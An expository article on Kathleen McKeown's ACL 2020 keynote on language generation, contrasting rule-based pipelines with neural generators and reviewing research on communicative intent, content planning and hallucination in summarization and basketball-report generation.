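# Kathleen McKeown's ACL 2020 keynote on language generation and the state of the field

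## The talk and the two ways of generating text

Natural language generation (NLG) means producing text by computer from data, other text or a prompt. Examples include chatbots and programs that turn tables of share prices into market reports. NLG is a branch of natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language. For decades researchers wrote generators largely by hand, using rules and grammars. Kathleen McKeown said in Amazon Science's *Amazon Scholar Kathleen McKeown takes stock of natural-language processing* (2020) that neural networks brought startling advances in 2014, mostly in machine translation, and that the whole field shifted within two or three years.

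McKeown is a computer scientist at Columbia University who has worked on generation and summarization since her doctorate in 1982. Her early system TEXT planned a whole paragraph before putting it into words, and a later one, Newsblaster, identified the events in each day's news and summarized each one. On 6 July 2020 she gave a keynote titled "Rewriting the Past: Assessing the Field through the Lens of Language Generation" at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for NLP. She discussed what neural networks had achieved and what the field might still need from the methods they had displaced.

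### The occasion

ACL had planned the meeting for Seattle, and McKeown's (2025) CV still lists the keynote there. Because of the pandemic, the society held the meeting online for the first time. Attendees watched a 45-minute recording and then asked McKeown questions live for half an hour.

The field was growing fast. In their preface to ACL's *The 58th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2020), the program chairs reported 3,429 submissions, more than twice as many as two years earlier. They also opened a special track on "Taking Stock of Where We've Been and Where We're Going", for papers that would help researchers judge their progress and decide where to go next.

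Several of the papers in that track were skeptical. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller won its best-paper award for arguing that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Their paper had drawn 970 views by 13 July, the most of any paper in the count reproduced in *ACL 2020 Highlights* (tayciryahmed, 2020). Tal Linzen, who received an honorable mention, objected that researchers were training models on huge amounts of text, and that the same models might learn nothing from the amount a person gets. Doubts about the shift to neural methods were therefore already respectable at the meeting McKeown addressed.

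At the end of May 2020, OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), far more than its predecessors. The theme cannot have been a response to GPT-3, since the chairs had to announce the track months earlier, before authors could submit to it. It is less clear whether McKeown's talk took GPT-3 into account. When she spoke to Amazon Science ahead of the meeting, she singled out BERT as a powerful tool. BERT is an older Google network that captures sentence structure well and that researchers can adapt to a new task with little data. Her verdict on neural generators, meaning trained networks that write text one small piece at a time, probably concerns the systems researchers had been using up to the spring of 2020.

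### What is known of the talk

In the abstract, McKeown (2020), in *Rewriting the Past*, wrote that neural networks had done so well that they had "almost succeeded in rewriting the field as we knew it". She set herself three questions:

1. Where have neural networks been particularly successful?
2. Where might approaches from the past still be valuable?
3. Where does the field need to turn if it is to get beyond its current success?

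To answer them she interviewed experts in the field and built clips of the interviews into the talk.

It is unclear who the experts were, because the abstract does not name them and tayciryahmed describes them only as some of the most renowned NLP researchers. McKeown also interviewed the linguist and computer scientist Bonnie Webber for the same meeting, but this does not show that Webber appeared in the keynote. *Kathy McKeown Interviews Bonnie Webber* (Webber, 2021) explains that the interview replaced the usual speech by the winner of ACL's Lifetime Achievement Award.

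The conference page links to a recording of the talk. No transcript or slides appear to be public, so the written record consists of the abstract and notes by viewers, including Vered Shwartz, a group at the research laboratory NAVER LABS Europe, and a blogger who writes as tayciryahmed.

The blog post by tayciryahmed gives a detailed account, in the order of the three questions. On the present, McKeown credited neural networks with solving many applications robustly, using simpler models for translation, summarization and dialogue. Other researchers (presumably in the clips) praised attention, the mechanism by which a network weighs the parts of its input against one another. On the past, she recalled that researchers studied individual examples closely and judged systems by reading small batches of output. For the future, she urged people to tackle tasks that deep learning cannot solve,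 to go back to examining data closely, and to choose problems because they matter rather than because a data set is available. She also wanted more work across disciplines and more analysis of what systems produce.

According to the same post, McKeown said that neural generators do not speak with purpose or say what they mean. She also said that they do not choose words and sentence structures intentionally, or plan long texts, as people do.

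*Highlights of ACL 2020* (Shwartz, 2020), notes republished by the website TOPBOTS (2020), records a different part of the argument. McKeown said that leaderboards, which publicly rank systems by their scores on a shared test set, do not always help the field advance. Benchmarks tend to capture the common cases (the head of the distribution), whereas researchers should be looking at the many rare ones (the tail). She added that general-purpose models make it difficult to analyze progress on any specific task.

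The remarks about leaderboards and the tail appear in both Shwartz's report and tayciryahmed's, but tayciryahmed's post links to Shwartz's and has some similar phrasing, so it may not be an independent account. The claim about purpose appears in tayciryahmed's post but not in Shwartz's notes or NAVER's. It is believable because it fits what McKeown said in *Andrew Ng with Kathleen McKeown*, an undated interview with the machine-learning teacher. She said there that neural generation and summarization lacked control, meaning a way to steer the output and make sure it is true to what its makers intend. But her words from the keynote are not in that interview, her workshop slides, or the lecture she gave on receiving an ACL award in 2025.

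Khalifa, Kim and colleagues (2020), from NAVER, noted that the keynote "focused very much" on summarization, although its announced topic was language generation. McKeown had told Amazon Science to expect both summarization and generation more broadly. Readers can check a summary against its source text, but they have no such source for a chatbot's conversation or a program's story. Her criticisms therefore rest mostly on the kind of generation where mistakes are easiest to catch, and applying them to other kinds requires further argument.

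### The pipeline

McKeown's second question was about older approaches. In generation, this mainly means the pipeline, a chain of separate programs that each pass their result to the next. The input might be a table of one day's trading, with the minute-by-minute levels of several stock indexes and the number of shares sold.

The first program selects content. Most of the table is not worth reporting, so it keeps, say, two facts: the indexes rose strongly when the market opened, and they lost half the gain by noon. The next step puts these in order, here by time of day. Selecting and ordering together make up content planning, deciding what to say before choosing any words. The result is still not English. The entry for the first fact might look like this:

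> subject: stock indexes; change: up; manner: strong; time: market opening

The next step is sentence planning, in which the system decides whether to put the two facts in one sentence and which words will express them. Choosing words is harder than looking them up in a dictionary because the choices depend on one another. In the Ng interview, McKeown illustrated this with two examples from her work with Michael Elhadad and Jacques Robin. In "Wall Street indexes opened strongly", the verb expresses the time and the adverb expresses the manner. In "stock indexes surged at the start of the trading day", the verb expresses the manner and a phrase at the end gives the time. Elhadad, McKeown and Robin called such constraints floating. Neither time nor manner has a fixed position in the sentence, so once the verb expresses one, the program must find a place for the other.

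McKeown told Ng that in the 1980s, generation researchers borrowed from linguistics an account of how attention moves through a discourse. They used it to choose between a pronoun and a full noun phrase, or to pick a sentence structure that made one thing more prominent. They also drew on philosophy, using John Searle's work on intention and Paul Grice's work on what speakers convey without stating it. They wanted to build these theories into programs so that a system would have a reason for choosing one wording over another. This is the background to the complaint about purpose, since a researcher trained in that tradition expects a generator to contain an explicit record of its communicative intent, which is what an utterance should achieve with its hearer.

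The last stage is realization, in which a grammar turns the planned content and chosen words into a correct sentence. It makes the verb agree with its subject, sets the tense and puts the words in order. A good grammar also lets the system express a simple proposition in several ways. McKeown made this point about programs such as FUF and Penman in *Uphill Battles in Language Generation*.

The entry for the first fact, the line containing "manner: strong", matters most for the later argument. A person or another program can read that line before the system writes any text. If the indexes barely moved, the error is visible there and someone can correct it. If the plan is right but the sentence comes out as "stock indexes plunged", the fault must lie in the later choice of words. This approach took a lot of labor, because people had to write rules for what counts as news on a stock exchange,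 and then separate rules for basketball.

### One token at a time

A neural generator has no such chain of programs. Its designers train one network to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and produce text by running that prediction again and again. The survey *Neural Language Generation* (2020) separates free-text generation, where the network has only its own earlier words to go on, from conditional generation, where the user also supplies an input. Summaries and market reports belong to the conditional kind, for which the standard formula is:

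p(y | x) = ∏ₜ₌₁ᵀ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the input, such as an article or the trading table, and y is the output text, a sequence of T tokens y₁ to y_T. The left side is the probability of the whole output given the input. On the right, p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) is the probability of the token at position t given the input and all earlier tokens, and ∏ multiplies these probabilities from the first position to the last. Free-text generation uses the same formula without x.

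The equation is an identity from probability theory and holds for any way of assigning probabilities to texts, including a human writer's habits. All the substance is in how the network estimates each factor. During training it receives inputs paired with texts that people wrote, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters so that the human text becomes more probable, token by token. In practice the algorithm works with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

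log p(y | x) = Σₜ₌₁ᵀ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

In this example, x is again the trading table, and the probabilities below are invented. The program always picks the most probable token, which is the simplest policy.

| Step | Text so far | Most probable next tokens | Token taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (none) | Indexes 0.50, Stocks 0.30 | Indexes |
| 2 | Indexes | opened 0.40, surged 0.35 | opened |
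| 3 | Indexes opened | strongly 0.50, higher 0.40 | strongly |
| 4 | Indexes opened strongly | full stop 0.80, on 0.10 | full stop |
| 5 | Indexes opened strongly. | end of text 0.90 | end of text |

The probability of the whole output is 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.90, or 0.072. Many systems choose the next token at random, weighted by the probabilities, so the same input can produce different texts on different runs.

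McKeown's floating constraint appears again at step 2. If the program had drawn "surged", the verb would have expressed the manner but not the time. A well-trained network would then give a high probability to "at", because writers often say when a surge happened. It would also give some probability to a full stop, and if the program drew that, the text would read "Indexes surged." with no time. A pipeline would still have the time on its list of things to express, whereas the neural procedure has only a tendency learned from examples. Each token also affects the probabilities of all later ones, so a wrong verb at step 2 shapes the rest of the sentence.

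This doesn't prove that a neural generator cannot plan. The formula describes the order in which tokens come out, but not what the network computes before the first one. A network could in principle determine the end of a sentence before producing its beginning. But an engineer would find it much harder to see what is coming than with a pipeline, because the network has no separate step that produces the content for inspection before the wording begins. The engineer can read the input, the finished text and the probabilities for the next token. Anything the network has worked out in advance is in the numbers passing through its layers, which can't be read without special tools.

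## What neural methods gained and what they lost

By 2020 most of the field had stopped using readable plans. In *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, Church and Liberman (2021) observed that nearly all papers at the leading conferences used machine learning and many favored end-to-end systems, in which a single network replaces the whole pipeline.

### The case for end-to-end learning

Church and Liberman take the case for such systems from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. LeCun says that all AI relies on some representation of its input, and that in older work people built this representation themselves. They wrote a feature extractor, a program that picks out the properties that matter, and published many papers on which properties help a machine read handwritten digits or tell a chair from a table. If engineers train the whole system at once,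 it finds useful features by itself. In the stock-market example, nobody has to write down what makes a price movement newsworthy if there are enough old reports to learn from.

Something similar happened with word meaning. WordNet, a hand-built database, sorts words into about 117,000 sets of synonyms and links the sets by relations such as "is a kind of". A neural system represents each word as a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, which it learns from the company the word keeps in ordinary text. The similarity of two words with vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

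cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Words that appear in similar contexts get vectors with a cosine near 1. Later networks such as BERT also adjust the vector to the sentence, so "edged" gets one vector in a basketball report and another in a gardening column. Nobody has to label the data, which makes it easier to move to a new language or subject. However, antonyms such as "won" and "lost" also tend to get similar vectors because they appear in much the same sentences. This is a problem for sports reports, which must not confuse the two.

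In tayciryahmed's account of the keynote, neural networks had made AI simpler to build and deploy, and so opened it to more people. The other researchers praised gains of different kinds, including attention, better representations, benchmark results, and the success of neural generators compared with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words just before it.

The claim that neural systems are easier to build has the weakest support. Ehud Reiter, who has spent his career on programs that explain data to people, wrote that nobody has good evidence on this. The weak evidence available suggested that when the input is data, rule-based systems took no longer to build than neural ones, and perhaps less time. When the BBC used software from the company Arria to write stories about a UK election, there was no collection of earlier texts to train a neural network on. End-to-end learning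 saves labor mainly when other people have already written many example texts.

Neural systems can also be harder to repair. Church and Liberman quote a Google team working on speech synthesis that expected end-to-end systems to make embarrassing, hard-to-fix errors on arbitrary text. The team recommended keeping the network and adding traditional grammars to limit its output. LeCun had less patience with worries about opaque systems, and at a 2017 debate he asked the audience which they wanted: "The one that is explainable, or the one that actually works?"

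### The basketball example

McKeown had doubts about neural methods before the keynote. In slides for a 2016 workshop, she listed gains and losses under separate headings. The gains were robustness, the ability to work in purely statistical settings, and good results in summarization and in some question answering, image captioning and explanation. Under "What Have We Lost?" she listed the ability to reason about the constraints on language use, then asked why people say things the way they do and when to use different words and styles.

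Her example was a basketball result. A writer can say that the Denver Nuggets "beat the Celtics with a narrow margin, 102-101" or that they "edged out the Celtics". This is another case of the floating constraint, because "edged out" conveys the narrowness of the win in the verb itself, while "beat" leaves it to a separate phrase.

To choose between them, a rule-based system needs knowledge that somebody has to write. It needs a rule that turns the score into a judgment, for instance that a margin of three points or less counts as narrow. It needs a lexicon, with entries something like these:

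> beat: result = win; manner = not expressed
>
> edge out: result = win; manner = narrow

It also needs sentence frames, which map parts of the content onto parts of a sentence. The frame for "beat" has the winner as subject, the loser as object and an optional final phrase for the manner. The frame for "edge out" should omit that phrase, since "edged out the Celtics with a narrow margin" is redundant.

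Even then both sentences are correct, so the system needs a basis for choosing between them. Suppose the Nuggets had also won their two previous games. The program could put the streak at the end of the sentence, as in another of McKeown's examples, "The Jazz defeated the Bulls for their third straight win". Putting the narrow margin there too would make the ending cluttered, so the program could convey the margin with the verb "edged out" instead. A developer could trace that choice through the rules.

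Researchers had begun to give up hand-written grammars before neural networks took over. Under "Today's methods", the slides describe programs that learn whole templates from box scores and game reports, with gaps for the winner, the loser and the streak. A language model then ranks the candidate sentences. In the slide's example, it ranks the ungrammatical "The Jazz defeated the Bulls to a third straight win" last without anyone having to write grammar rules.

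A neural generator has no readable entry for "edge out". After writing "The Denver Nuggets", it has only probabilities for the next word, such as "edged" or "beat". Reporters mostly write "edged" after close games, so training on their reports should make a one-point margin raise the probability of "edged". After "edged out the Celtics", a manner phrase becomes unlikely because reporters seldom add one. The network can therefore satisfy the constraint even though no one stated it. But a developer can't easily explain why it wrote "edged", beyond saying that sportswriters tend to use the word in such cases.

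A sentence generated by a neural system may be just as good as one from an earlier system, but the field has lost the account of why it is good, which not everyone wanted. LeCun was defending machines that work, whereas McKeown's slides described the original goal of the research as finding out why people say things the way they do. In *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About*, Nissim (2026) asked whether the field still cares about language, and called for a clearer distinction between models designed as products and models designed as tools for studying language. Most of what McKeown regretted losing belongs to the study of language. A company selling sports reports could probably do without it, but would still need to know when to change style, because customers notice.

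### Whether a generator needs a purpose

The keynote's criticism that neural generators do not speak with purpose goes further than the slides do. It could mean that the text reads as though nobody wanted anything from the reader, or that nothing inside the machine functions as an intention. Better training might fix the text, but it could not help a machine that is incapable of having intentions.

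At the same meeting Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued for something close to the stronger claim. They define meaning as a relation, a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents they can evoke. Understanding means recovering the intent from the expression. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that somebody should open. A network trained on text alone sees only the expressions, so Bender and Koller argue that it cannot learn meaning, however much text it sees.

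Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two people on separate islands. It doesn't know what the words refer to, but it becomes very good at predicting replies and can pass as one of the islanders in small talk. When the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts, it answers "Cool idea, great job!", and the reply works because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models are far better at such questions, so the case now depends on the argument in principle.

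Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, objected that critiques of this kind misrepresent how complex the notions of meaning and understanding are. A more testable reply came from Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*. People wrote the training text, and they usually had reasons to. In Andreas's model a writer with beliefs B and desires D forms a communicative intention I, which leads to an utterance U. The probability of an utterance is then a sum over all the beliefs, desires and intentions that could have led to it:

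p(U) = Σ p(B, D) · p(I | B, D) · p(U | I)

The network sees only U. But suppose it has to continue a text that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To predict well, it needs some estimate of what else such a writer believes and is trying to do. For intentions, this comes out as:

p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(next token | I, text so far) · p(I | text so far)

The sum is over the possible intentions I. A network has to compute the left side accurately, and an internal estimate of I would help, even though nobody ever shows it an intention.

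Andreas tested this on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of their articles without labeling the authors. After five tokens of an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for one of the consistent types, the network produced text typical of that type 89% of the time.

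The clearest case with real text is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. That unit alone predicted good or bad ratings with 92% accuracy, although the network was trained without ratings. By fixing the unit at its highest or lowest value, the researchers could make the network write praise or complaints. In a study of laboratory instructions, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Andreas edited a network's representation of a beaker to mark it as empty. The network then never produced an instruction to pour the beaker out.

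Evidence about goals is thinner. Stephanie Lin and colleagues wrote questions whose most common answer on the internet is false, and found that large models did worse on them than small ones. When the prompt described a Professor Smith who wanted to answer truthfully, the share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to only 58%. It fell below 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. The model could evidently produce some true answers that it did not give by default.

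These experiments show that, at least in narrow cases, something inside a generator plays the part of an intention, and changing it changes the words. It is not the network's own purpose, though. Andreas says that the encyclopedia network as a whole has no communicative intent, since it writes as one kind of author and then as another. Bender and Koller could add that a unit for "liked the product" is not tied to any actual product.

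Speaking with purpose also requires some idea of the hearer, and none of Andreas's case studies tests whether a model has one. The nearest is a GPT-3 sample about dropping a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber, in which a physicist predicts the right result and a character who has never seen the demonstration predicts the wrong one. Tracking a character's beliefs is a start, but it is not the same as fitting an explanation to the reader. The GPT-3 version Andreas used also came from OpenAI's work on training with human feedback, so the sample is not a clean test of what a model can learn from text alone.

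Most current models would not cleanly test Bender and Koller's argument either, because it concerns training on form alone. Nissim describes three usual stages of training: predicting text, learning to follow instructions, and adjusting to human preferences. Newer systems may also learn from outcomes outside language, such as whether a piece of code runs. One of Bender and Koller's examples is a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub but never shown what the programs do. They concede that unit tests, which pair inputs with correct outputs, could supply part of what is missing, and they suggest learning from conversations marked for success.

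Training on human preferences also brings in something like a hearer, because people's judgments of the network's output change the network. The substitute is crude, since the person rating an answer is often not the person who needed it. Even so, an intention can evidently affect the choice of words without being written down in readable form. An explicit record like the pipeline's is still valuable because a developer can check it and change it on purpose.

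### Control of style, and a forecast

Engineers can change some things without such a record. Nissim describes a 2024 method that gets a model to work in Italian by shifting its internal activity as it runs, using 20 machine-translated examples and leaving its parameters unchanged. Training on examples is more common, and the style then depends on those examples, whereas in a rule-based system somebody would have had to decide what good Italian was. Several Italian models of 2023 and 2024 learned to follow instructions from examples that GPT-3.5 had translated from English. Most of the translations were usable, but one contained an anagram that no longer worked, and another mentioned a Bloody Mary at 7:30 in the morning, which Nissim doubts is a typical Italian breakfast. Nissim picked these examples for effect, and they are weak evidence of how well the best models of 2026 write Italian.

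McKeown still considered control an unsolved problem in 2025. According to Columbia University's *Retrospective and Future Views*, she called on academic researchers in her award lecture that year to balance industry's focus on large language models with work on controllability and interpretability.

By then such models had already proved one forecast wrong. Five weeks after the keynote, Reiter (2020), in *Is GPT3 Useful for NLG?*, wrote that he would be very surprised if GPT-3 had "a transformational impact on NLG", though he acknowledged that he had not used it. In June Reiter (2020), in *OpenAI GPT System*, had compared the GPT models to autocomplete and noted that their basic form ignores numeric data. He thought that reports on data needed 99.99% accuracy, which ruled out any system that hallucinates. A chatbot might answer "Great idea!" to a user who was hinting at suicide, much as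 the octopus praised the catapult. He also doubted that GPT-3 could write a sensible story of 5,000 words. The uses he still saw were advertising, where people don't expect accuracy, and helping developers write rules.

He was wrong about the impact. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and Meta released its LLaMA large language models (LLMs) soon afterwards. According to Nissim's history, Italian researchers then began adapting LLaMA for tasks such as summarization and question answering, whereas earlier teams had trained smaller generators from scratch. By 2026, the most-read posts on Reiter's blog included "What LLMs cannot do" and "Well structured input data helps LLMs".

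Reiter, a skeptic who had never tried GPT-3, thought it might help developers by suggesting alternative wordings, but he did not trust it to decide what a text should report. Suggesting wordings is a form of lexical choice, the part of the pipeline McKeown's slides were about.

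## Content planning and faithfulness to the source

According to tayciryahmed's report of the keynote, McKeown said that neural generators do not plan long texts or say what they mean. Neither the report nor the talk's abstract mentions hallucination (content that the source does not support) or faithfulness (saying only what the source supports), though the second remark could be read as a complaint about made-up facts. In later lecture slides, McKeown (2024) wrote that hallucination introduces "lies" and called this the faithfulness problem for summarization.

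This section covers content planning and faithfulness together because, in older systems, the plan that organized the text also kept out invented facts. They are still different things, since a text can be well organized without being true, or the reverse.

### How TEXT planned a paragraph

*The TEXT System for Natural Language Generation* (McKeown, 1982) describes a program that answered questions about a US naval research database of vehicles and weapons. TEXT could not read English, so users had to enter questions in a simple notation, such as "(definition SHIP)" for "What is a ship?"

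TEXT first selected a set of relevant facts. For a definition, these were the facts closest to the object in the database: the class above it, the types below it and its attributes. TEXT could leave some of these facts out of its answer, but it could not add others.

TEXT then picked a schema, a standard pattern for ordering kinds of statement. McKeown had studied explanatory texts and found that people define things in fairly regular ways. They usually say what class something belongs to before they give examples, for instance. The schema for "What is a ship?" ran as follows:

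1. Identify the object by its class and a distinguishing feature.
2. Add any number of analogies, subtypes or attributes.
3. Give one or more examples or pieces of evidence.
4. Optionally, add a further description.
5. Optionally, give another example or piece of evidence.

A second schema divides the object into its subtypes. It suited objects high in the database's hierarchy, where there is little to say about the object itself. To answer a question about guided projectiles, TEXT used this schema and described torpedoes and missiles in turn.

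Next, TEXT went through the schema and searched the pool for facts to fill each place. Often several would fit, and the focus rules chose between them. The rules gave priority to a fact about something the last sentence had just introduced, then to one about the current topic, and then to one about an earlier topic. McKeown reasoned that a speaker who passes over a new item will have to introduce it again later, while one who drops a topic implies there is nothing more to say about it. If several facts were still left, TEXT chose the one with the most links to what the last sentence had introduced. This kept related properties together, so a description of a balloon would cover its colors before moving on to its size.

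For the ship, TEXT skipped the second entry in the schema and filled the other four. The first entry became "A ship is a water-going vehicle that travels on the surface." The next sentence continued with surface travel, naming the two database fields related to it, displacement and draft. TEXT then listed other fields, such as maximum speed and fuel, and ended with the figures for one class of ship.

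Only at this point did a grammar turn the entries into English, with the help of a record of what each one focused on.

TEXT's prose was stiff and full of capitalized field names. The system also assumed the same untrained reader every time, and McKeown listed a model of the user as future work. But as long as the grammar worked correctly, TEXT stated only facts from its pool.

### A fact the table lacks

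The figures below come from an example basketball game in *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (Puduppully, Dong and Lapata, 2018).

| Team | Wins | Losses | Points | Rebounds | Assists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Celtics | 5 | 4 | 105 | 47 | 22 |
| Indiana Pacers | 4 | 6 | 99 | 40 | 17 |

Suppose a neural generator is given a table of basketball statistics and writes, "The Celtics edged out the Pacers 105-99 for their third straight win." The sentence could have come from a newspaper, and the teams and score are right. But the table gives only the number of Celtics wins, not their order, so it does not support "third straight win". The phrase is probable because sportswriters often end a sentence that way. A planner would have prevented this error at content selection, because it selects only from the records in the table. None of them mentions a streak,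 so the later steps would have had no streak to express.

"Edged out" is a different kind of mistake. If a narrow win means three points or less, as in the rule sketched earlier, a six-point win is too large for the phrase. This error would arise at lexical choice even if the content plan were perfect. In *Challenging NLG datasets and tasks*, Reiter counts both misleading words and factual mistakes as accuracy errors, and considers both unacceptable in most reports on data.

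Networks learn such behavior from human-written training texts. The journalist who covered this game called both teams "injury-riddled", presumably knowing about injuries that the columns above don't record. A network trained on thousands of these reports learns that such remarks are common, but cannot determine when they are true.

### Planning in basketball reports

In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) measured how often generated text matches its source data. They collected about 4,900 professionally written game reports, averaging 337 words, and paired each with a table of about 628 records. They trained several networks to write reports from the tables, then used another program to extract facts from the output, such as a player's points, and checked them against the table. The best network's facts matched 71.8% of the time, compared with 99.3%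 for a simple template with blanks for the names and numbers.

One of the neural reports opened with the Utah Jazz beating the Houston Rockets 117-91 in Salt Lake City. A few sentences later, it described the Rockets out-rebounding the Rockets 49-49 and securing the victory "in front of their home crowd".

The hand-written template was less faithful than its score suggests. It ended every report by stating that one team would next play the Dallas Mavericks at home and the other would travel to play the Bulls, whatever the real schedule was. The extraction program mainly identified names paired with numbers, so it evidently missed these errors.

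Puduppully and colleagues put a planner inside a network. They split the probability of a report into two factors:

p(y | r) = Σ_z p(z | r) · p(y | r, z)

Here r is the table, y is the report and z is a content plan, a list of records in the order the report should mention them. One part of the network picks the records one by one, and another part writes the text from the list. The journalists left no plans to train on, so the researchers reconstructed them by extracting the facts from each report in order. To write a new report, the system searches for the most probable plan and then for the most probable text given that plan, rather than summing over all possible plans. A developer can therefore read the plan before the system writes any text, as with TEXT.

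The share of extracted facts that matched the table rose to 87.5%, from 74.8% for Wiseman and colleagues' best system on the same test. The share reached 89.2% on a separate set of games when the researchers supplied plans taken from the journalists' own reports. Human-written reports had scored 91.8% in the earlier study, which left little room for improvement on this measure.

Human raters found a larger gap. They counted 1.09 contradictions of the table per sentence without the planner, 0.90 with it, and 0.28 in the journalists' reports. Sentences from the planning system also contained more correct facts. Of the facts raters could check, the share that contradicted the table was about 25% without the planner, 16% with it, and 9% in the journalists' reports.

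Every entry in these plans points to a real record, so the remaining contradictions must have arisen in the part of the system that writes the text. In one sample, the system wrote that the Golden State Warriors had won five of their last six games, the same kind of claim as the Celtics' streak, and then gave the Warriors their opponents' win-loss record. TEXT used a grammar that could express only what was in its plan, whereas Puduppully and colleagues used a neural network trained on sportswriters' work, which can add claims that are not in the plan, such as a winning streak.

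### Summaries that invent and summaries that copy

In summarization the source is a text, so the system can copy from it. McKeown's 2024 slides include a chat in which Orion writes that he misses someone. His friend Cordelia thinks he means a boyfriend who cheated on him, but he means his rat, which has died. An extractive summary would string together pieces of Orion's messages. An abstractive summary, written in new words, is "Orion's rat died and he misses him". It reads much better, but a system that writes in new words can get some of them wrong.

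At ACL 2020, where McKeown gave her keynote, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues presented *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, which measured how often summarization systems hallucinated, or wrote something the source did not support. They had four neural systems summarize each of 500 BBC articles in one sentence, and three trained annotators marked the hallucinations. Depending on the system, 73% to 79% of the summaries contained words that all three annotators had marked. One summary described Sadiq Khan, then a candidate for mayor of London, as a former mayor.

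The human-written reference texts did no better, at 77%. BBC journalists had written these sentences to introduce their articles, and often included a first name or a date that the article did not repeat. The networks had trained on more than 200,000 such pairs, and training rewards a network for matching the human text, whether or not that text is faithful. The networks therefore learned to add details missing from the article, but had to guess at facts the journalists had known. Even for the best system, more than 90% of the hallucinations were false.

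Maynez and colleagues distinguished this kind of addition from misrepresentations of what the article does contain. Such misrepresentations appeared in 17% to 20% of the systems' summaries but in only 7% of the journalists', so the training data cannot explain all of them. The system that had first been trained on a large amount of general text was the most faithful of the four. These were small networks by the standards of 2026, and little can be inferred from the rates about current systems. The explanation still shows that a network can learn to hallucinate from accurate journalism.

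Maynez and colleagues also tried using a separate network to pick, from the four systems' summaries of each article, the one the article was most likely to support. This raised the share of faithful summaries from 27% to about 32%. They warned that a system could easily cheat on such a test by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always supports.

In *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, including McKeown, asked whether existing methods for improving faithfulness actually improved it. They divided training examples into four groups by how many of the summary's words came from the source, and trained a network on each group. These four networks served as controls, showing how much faithfulness a system gains from copying alone. For 200 articles, three people judged whether each summary was faithful.

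The table gives their results on a headline-writing task. The last column is a straight-line estimate from the two nearest control networks.

| System | Words taken from the source | Judged faithful | Expected from copying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Dropping training examples the network predicts badly | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Training only on words that pass a factual check | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
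| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

The two methods in the middle rows both beat the ordinary network, but they also copy more, and neither does better than a control network that copies as much.

The researchers built the selector in the last row themselves. For each article, it scored the four control networks' summaries with a checker trained on human judgments, then chose the one that copied least among those that passed. Its choices were slightly more faithful than the ordinary network's summaries and copied much less. When the researchers used the human judgments themselves to choose, faithfulness reached 98%, with even less copying. The four summaries therefore almost always included a faithful one in fresh words, and the hard part was recognizing it. The task was easy because the source was only the first sentence of a news article.

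No part of the selector plans anything. It improves faithfulness by checking finished texts, so planning is not the only way to get there.

McKeown's group tested planning for summaries in a later study, *Generating EDU Extracts for Plan-Guided Summary Re-Ranking* (Adams, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023). It defined a plan as a set of short, roughly clause-length fragments of the article. One network proposed 16 different plans, a second wrote a summary for each, and a third program ranked the summaries and kept the best. Usually, a single network writes all 16 summaries, with no guarantee that they differ. Adams and colleagues found that such summaries often covered the same material and became less relevant further down the list.

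For 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles, human raters found that the plan-guided summaries contained 44% of the facts in the reference text, compared with 37% for the strongest of the usual methods. The approach also worked with GPT-3.5, a much larger model, when the researchers marked the planned fragments in the article and told it to summarize only those. On a collection of very short BBC summaries, however, the approach did not improve word overlap with the reference text.

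These results concern relevance, and Adams and colleagues state that they did not study faithfulness. Their planner can only copy from the article, so its plans contain nothing invented. But the second network didn't follow the plans exactly, and the match between the planned fragments and those the summaries used was about 82 out of 100. As with the basketball reports, the plan helped the system choose the right content but didn't guarantee that it would add nothing else.

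### Whether planning must be a separate step

TEXT and the system of Puduppully and colleagues both finish the plan before choosing any words. *Neural Data-to-Text Generation with Dynamic Content Planning* (2020) describes a network that selects records while it writes, so that the words already written can influence which fact comes next. The network scored higher than earlier neural systems on accuracy, choice of facts and ordering. The focus rules in TEXT similarly made each choice depend on the previous statement, but they worked on facts rather than words.

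Some tasks seem to need no separate plan. In one well-known challenge, systems turn a handful of database facts into text, a problem that van Miltenburg and Lin (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, consider more or less solved for English. But the facts are chosen in advance, so the results show that one network can handle the wording, but not whether it can also decide what is worth saying.

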